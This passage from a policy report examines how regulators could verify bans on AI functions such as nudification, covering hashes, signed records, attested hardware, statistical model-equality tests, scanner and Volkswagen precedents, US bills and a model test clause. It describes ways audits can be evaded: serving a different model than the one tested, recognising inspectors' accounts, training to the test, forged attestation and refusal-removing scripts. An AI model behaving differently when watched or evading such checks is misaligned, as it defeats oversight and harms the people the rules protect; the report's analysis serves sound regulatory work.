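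Tests involving intimate images of adults are easier to run lawfully, because volunteers can consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten nudification sites with an AI-generated picture, which required no consent, and none of the sites rejected it on content grounds. But the EU's ban protects only identifiable people, so a site could argue that it would have treated a real photograph differently. Mantzarlis and Shultz conclude that regulators need either full visibility into how these sites process uploads or a legal safe harbour for tests with real, donated photographs.

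Outside testers also risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. This promise would remove an obstacle to independent testing, but it could not protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

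A provider could give an inspector a model that passes every test, then serve its customers a different one. The difference may be innocent, such as a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or it may be deliberate. Several techniques could help the inspector detect a substitution.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The provider can publish the hash of the tested weights without revealing the weights. If an inspector later finds a file with the same hash on the provider's servers, that file contains the tested weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and make the same comparison.

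A matching hash doesn't prove that the server used that file to answer customers, and it covers only the data that was hashed. If Anthropic stores one set of weights for both Fable and Mythos, the weight hashes would match even though the products have different safeguards. Someone could also add a LoRA that lets a model undress people in images, without changing the original file. An inspector therefore needs hashes of the filters, instructions and add-ons as well. But even a harmless correction to a filter would change its hash, and somebody would have to decide whether to repeat the tests.

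**Signed records** can show which version a provider says it used and when. The provider signs each entry with a secret digital key and includes the hash of the previous entry. If it later alters an old entry, the following hashes no longer match, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. The signature proves who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was true or that the provider recorded every model it ran. In an investigation, though, a false record could expose the provider to a fine for misleading the AI Office.

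**Secure hardware** depends less on the provider's word. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. To certify a test, the processor would:

1. load the weights and the inspector's test program into the isolated area
2. calculate hashes of both
3. run the test
4. sign a report containing the hashes and the results, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer

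The inspector can check the signature to confirm that this test produced these results on these weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama model. The provider did not have to reveal its weights to the auditor, and the auditor did not have to reveal the test questions to the provider.

This proves nothing about the model customers use unless their requests also go to attested hardware and someone checks its reports. It also requires trusting the chip, which is a serious weakness when the provider owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic in servers with Intel and AMD processors. They extracted secret keys, in some cases including signing keys that could be used to forge attestation reports.

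Even a perfect attestation does not fix gaps in the test it certifies. If the test used only plain English requests, signing the report would add no information about how the model handles requests in Morse code.

**Statistical checks** need no special hardware or cooperation from the company that runs the model. An inspector sends the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy, collects many answers from each and tests whether the two sets plausibly come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

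An inspector can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause is compression, different software or another model. A match is also weak evidence if the provider only occasionally substitutes another model. If the provider diverts 1% of requests at random, an inspector who sends 100 has about a 37% chance of never encountering the substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), found that tests based on text alone were unreliable at detecting subtle or partial substitutions. Checking the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many services don't provide those probabilities.

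The provider might also recognise the inspector's account and send its requests to the approved model while serving other users a different one. An inspector can make this harder by buying ordinary accounts under other names and mixing test prompts with everyday ones. But prompts that test for a forbidden function may themselves reveal the inspector.

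## What kind of ban could be verified?

Confirming which model a company is running only helps if the law sets a requirement that someone can test. Lawmakers have faced this problem with other technologies. The US banned radios that could pick up mobile phone calls, which prohibited an ability, much as a rule might require that a model lack a function. The EU banned devices that cheat emissions tests by making a vehicle behave differently during the test.

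### Scanning radios and phone calls

A scanning receiver, or scanner, is a radio that switches automatically between frequencies and can stop when it detects a signal. People use scanners to listen to emergency services, among other things. In the early 1990s, many could also pick up mobile phone calls, because analogue calls needed no decoding.

In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, to reject any scanner that could receive the cellular phone frequencies. The U.S. Code's *Devices which interfere with radio reception* extends the ban to scanners that a user could readily alter to receive those frequencies or equip with a decoder for digital calls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* (2009) gives examples of ready alteration, including clipping a wire, replacing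 a plug-in chip and using a personal computer to reprogram a chip.

The ban did not work very well at first. The House Committee on Commerce's report *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999) describes a 1997 hearing at which a demonstration showed how easily people could modify shop-bought scanners to intercept calls. The committee found that manufacturers were still not building scanners that effectively prevented this.

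The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) then set a measurable standard. A scanner had to reject cellular signals by at least 38 decibels at every frequency it could tune to, which meant that a cellular signal had to be about 6,300 times as powerful as a permitted one to come through equally clearly. Manufacturers also had to make the tuning circuits inaccessible and design the scanner so that tampering would probably disable it. When they applied for certification, they had to explain how they had measured the rejection and assess how vulnerable the scanner was to modification. Anyone who modified a scanner to receive cellular calls counted as its manufacturer, and the modification voided its certificate.

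The FCC also had to close loopholes. It extended the definition of a scanner to radios that switched between only two frequencies, to deter companies from avoiding the rules by scanning fewer than four. It defined "test equipment" so that nobody could sell an ordinary scanner under that name. The numerical standard also had to be corrected, because the 1999 wording mistakenly required scanners to reject signals of "38 dB or higher". The 2009 edition has "or lower".

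The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) repealed the standard on the grounds that it protected privacy from technology "that is now obsolete", and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, now lists the section as reserved. The statute was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026. Digital phones probably protected privacy more than the limits on scanners did. In 1999 the House Committee on Commerce estimated that equipment for intercepting a digital call cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $200 for an analogue one. People whose photographs are online have no comparable protection from nudification.

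### Cars that recognised the emissions test

EU law bans defeat devices, which detect a car's operating conditions and make its emissions controls less effective in normal use. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. For many years, officials checked emissions only in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers.

Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a car was being tested for emissions and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. In 2015 US regulators announced that some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

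The test was too predictable, even though the limit was a clear number and the laboratory's instruments were accurate. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without reading the software, by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2017, the EU introduced road tests with routes and driving styles that could vary within set limits. These tests were harder to cheat, but regulators in effect accepted a looser limit in return, at first letting cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

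### What a verifiable ban needs

These two cases suggest that a verifiable ban needs a measurable definition, a test that covers how people use the product, and a product that stays the same after the test and is somewhat hard to alter. General-purpose models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A definition is easiest to test against when a computer can check the result, such as whether an exploit gives the attacker control of the target machine. Trained reviewers would probably agree on whether most images realistically show a person's intimate parts, but they can't tell from the image whether that person consented. A workable definition therefore has to specify a test situation, such as a photograph of someone whose consent the product has no record of. Bans that depend on a setting, such as emotion inference at work, are harder to define this way because the same answer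 may be lawful elsewhere.

A laboratory can check a scanner's whole tuning range because it is limited, but nobody can try every prompt people might give a model. Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, as they do with a car, and either may behave differently if it detects a test. The closest equivalent to a road test is for testers to use the product through ordinary accounts and compare the results with records of actual use.

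A scanner's circuits also stay the same after it leaves the factory. But the provider of a hosted product, which runs on the provider's own servers, can change its model or filters at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. A certificate for a hosted product therefore has to lapse with each change. The published weights of an open model can't change in this way, but anyone can make an altered copy.

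The FCC's requirement that tampering disable the product has no good equivalent for open-weight models. The TAR defence, for example, ruined the model's writing. A hosted product resists alteration much better because customers never receive the weights.

The FCC's list of easy alterations could still be useful to the EU, whose ban on intimate images does not define "significant technical modification". Guidelines could list changes that are not significant, such as loading a publicly available add-on or running a published script that removes refusals. Developers would then know which changes to test before release. The FCC also treats anyone who modifies a scanner as its manufacturer, which is a good precedent for holding people responsible if they restore a forbidden function to an open model.

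A limit on what a hosted product gives its customers can therefore meet all four conditions reasonably well, but a requirement that a model's weights lack a function usually can't, because no test covers every way of getting the model to perform it.

### What a law could require instead of absence

Instead of requiring that a model lack a function, a legislature could try to prevent the forbidden outputs in several ways. An inspector would check something different under each, and companies could game all of them.

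| Requirement | What an inspector checks | How a company could game it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at the state of the art | Whether they match those of comparable products | Choose weak rivals for comparison | The provider, and a regulator that must keep up with the technology |
| Maximum failure rate under a stated attack effort | The number of forbidden outputs in a set test | Train to the test, detect the testers or keep retaking it | The provider, with small companies hit hardest |
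| Safety case reviewed by a regulator | Whether the evidence supports the provider's argument | Define the threat narrowly or leave out bad results | The provider, and a regulator that needs expert reviewers |
| Restricted access | Who can use the function and how the provider vetted them | Approve almost everyone | Legitimate users who have to apply or are turned away |
| Liability for actual outputs | Whether the product made the forbidden output | Delete logs or run the product through a company with no assets | Victims until they win compensation, then the provider |

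A state-of-the-art requirement, such as the one in the EU's adequacy standard, is weak on its own if the whole industry performs badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

A maximum failure rate is the easiest of these requirements to check, because an inspector can check it by counting forbidden outputs. It works best for common harms that each do limited damage, and is much less suitable for help with a biological weapon, where even one success could be catastrophic.

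For such harms, a safety case may be better because it can draw on many kinds of evidence. Besides the inability and control arguments, the provider can argue that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. The regulator has to judge whether the argument is sound, which requires much more expertise than counting failures.

Developers' existing safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks, show how such documents can fall short. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and phrases such as "may consider" often left companies free to decide later what to do. The study assessed what companies had promised, not whether they did it or how well their safeguards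 worked.

A company could have raised its score to 54% by matching the best practice in the group on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues recommend paired thresholds, which require a model's safeguards to reach a stated strength once its abilities reach a stated level. A law could use the same structure for a forbidden function. If an image model could undress people in images with its safeguards off, the provider would have to show that the finished product resisted a specified attack.

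California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and imposes fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Because each company writes its own framework, it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or using vaguer language. A regulator therefore needs the power to reject weak frameworks as well as to punish violations.

Restricted access allows useful work to continue, as when Anthropic offers Mythos to approved security researchers. The FCC similarly exempted scanners made and marketed exclusively for certain customers. An inspector can check application records and account logs fairly easily, but cannot tell from them what an approved user will do next.

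Liability for outputs is a useful addition to testing because nobody needs to predict every failure, and the output itself can be the evidence, as under Minnesota's nudification law. But liability only works if victims can identify the company, reach it through the courts and collect payment, so it would do little against an anonymous nudification site.

### The US bills of late 2026

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law, combine several of these approaches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

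Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. It relies on independent organisations for verification.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill is closest to the safety-case approach. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would certify that the developer followed it. An even weaker earlier draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

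Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under this discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. How verifiable the standards were would depend on how the government wrote them.

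Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act could also let the government in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast models' abilities grow or what resources go into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight. To verify such a ban, an inspector could check computing records and staff approvals without having to prove that a model was incapable of doing research alone. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the government would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models.

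Any approval requirement also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for regulating these models, warns that such a requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models. It suggests that, while there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That argument is much weaker for bans on functions such as nudification, where a regulator may have to deal with hundreds of small products.

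Those products would probably fall outside bills aimed at the largest models. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company can use a tiny fraction of that to train an image model that can undress people in photos.

### A model clause

A law that sets a maximum failure rate has to specify the test in detail. The terms below are for a hosted image editor, and all the numbers are illustrative.

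| Element | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Forbidden output | A realistic image that shows intimate parts of an identifiable adult in an uploaded photograph. The original did not show those parts, and the product has no record of the person's consent. Two of three trained reviewers must agree. |
| Random test | 10,000 requests drawn at random from a secret pool that the regulator builds from real attempts at misuse |
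| Attack test | 30 testers working separately, each with 40 hours of working time and 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip |
| Permitted modifications and tools | Any setting, add-on, fine-tuning service or connected tool that the provider offers customers, and any outside software. Testers may not have the weights or break into the provider's servers. |
| Pass mark for the random test | At most four forbidden outputs, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 |
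| Pass mark for the attack test | No tester finds a method that works on at least two of 20 new photographs |
| Lawful use | The product refuses no more than 1% of 5,000 ordinary edits to photographs of clothed people |
| Version | One hash covering the weights, filters, instructions, add-ons and tool settings |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if any component covered by the hash changes |

The photographs would show adult volunteers who had agreed to the test. The product would have no information about their consent, so it should respond as it would to any attempt to undress a stranger.

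The random test allows four failures because a test that allowed none would reject too many good products. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. But a product with a failure rate of one in 5,000 would have about a 45% chance of failing at least one of them. With 10,000 requests and four permitted failures, that product would pass about 95% of the time, while a product with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass only about 3% of the time.

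Attackers do not choose prompts at random, so the attack test needs a different calculation, in which the sample is the testers. Suppose a tester of this skill has a probability q of finding a working method in 40 hours. The chance that 30 independent testers all fail is then (1 − q)³⁰, which equals 5% when q is about 9.5%. If nobody succeeds, the regulator can be 95% confident that a similar person with the same time and tools has less than a 10% chance of success.

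That protection weakens as more people try. If 1,000 people of similar skill each had a 1% chance of success, about ten would succeed, and one could publish the method. A longer attack or a more skilled team could also do better. The regulator could test for longer or recruit more testers, but that would cost more.

A pass would show, at the stated confidence, that the named version met both limits during the test for requests like those in the pool and attackers like the testers. It would not show that the weights lacked the function or that another product using the same weights was safe. The regulator would still need attestation or repeated checks to confirm that customers were using the named version.

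Retakes would need limits too. A product with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 3% chance of passing the random test on a single attempt, but about a 45% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The regulator could publish every failed attempt and require the provider to make a real improvement before trying again.

### Objections to a fixed standard

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that technology changes too quickly for detailed legal standards. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, warned that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. This is a good argument against putting numbers such as "40 hours" in a statute, but without any numbers, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions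 about the same product.

A legislature could define the forbidden output and let a regulator set the number of tests and the pass mark. Congress and the FCC divided the work on radio scanners similarly. But the 38-decibel standard came seven years after the statute, which would be far too slow for AI. A regulator would probably need to review the number of tests and the pass mark at least once a year.

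A strict limit on forbidden outputs may also encourage a provider to block lawful ones. An image editor could meet the limit by refusing to edit any photograph of a person. The model clause prevents this by also testing ordinary edits, much as the House Committee on Commerce expected that privacy rules would not stop scanners from receiving emergency services and other permitted signals. A provider could still pass both tests while refusing every medical or consensual nude. The clause could require providers to allow those images, but they would then need a reliable way to verify consent, which would be expensive and could threaten users' privacy.

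The cost of testing could ruin a start-up, though OpenAI could easily afford it. At an assumed $150 an hour, the 30 testers would cost $180,000, not including computing or people to review the images. A regulator could fund the tests with a levy based on turnover, or let small companies share a standard filter that it had already tested. Each company would still need a shorter test of its finished product, because a good filter can fail if someone connects it incorrectly. Exempting small companies completely would make little sense for nudification, because many of the worst products come from them.

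Open-weight developers could not solve the problem by spending more. If the clause let testers retrain the model for a day, almost every known safeguard would fail, and the law would in practice ban open-weight releases of capable image models. If it let them use only the published version, a developer could pass with a refusal that anyone could remove in minutes. A compromise would let testers use public add-ons and cheap, widely available methods, but not develop new ones. This would catch the easiest misuse without making the developer responsible for everything a skilled attacker might do, but a new public add-on could make the result obsolete the day after the test.

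Any fixed test also gives providers a reason to train their products to pass it, as the Volkswagen case shows. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the requests and photographs secret, replacing them for each test, and running some tests through ordinary accounts. Providers could reasonably complain that they can't prepare for a secret test, so the regulator could publish the definition, the kinds of attack and the pass mark while withholding the individual requests. It could then compare the results with complaints and a sample of real requests. A product that passed but kept producing forbidden images for customers would need another inspection, even if its certificate had not expired.
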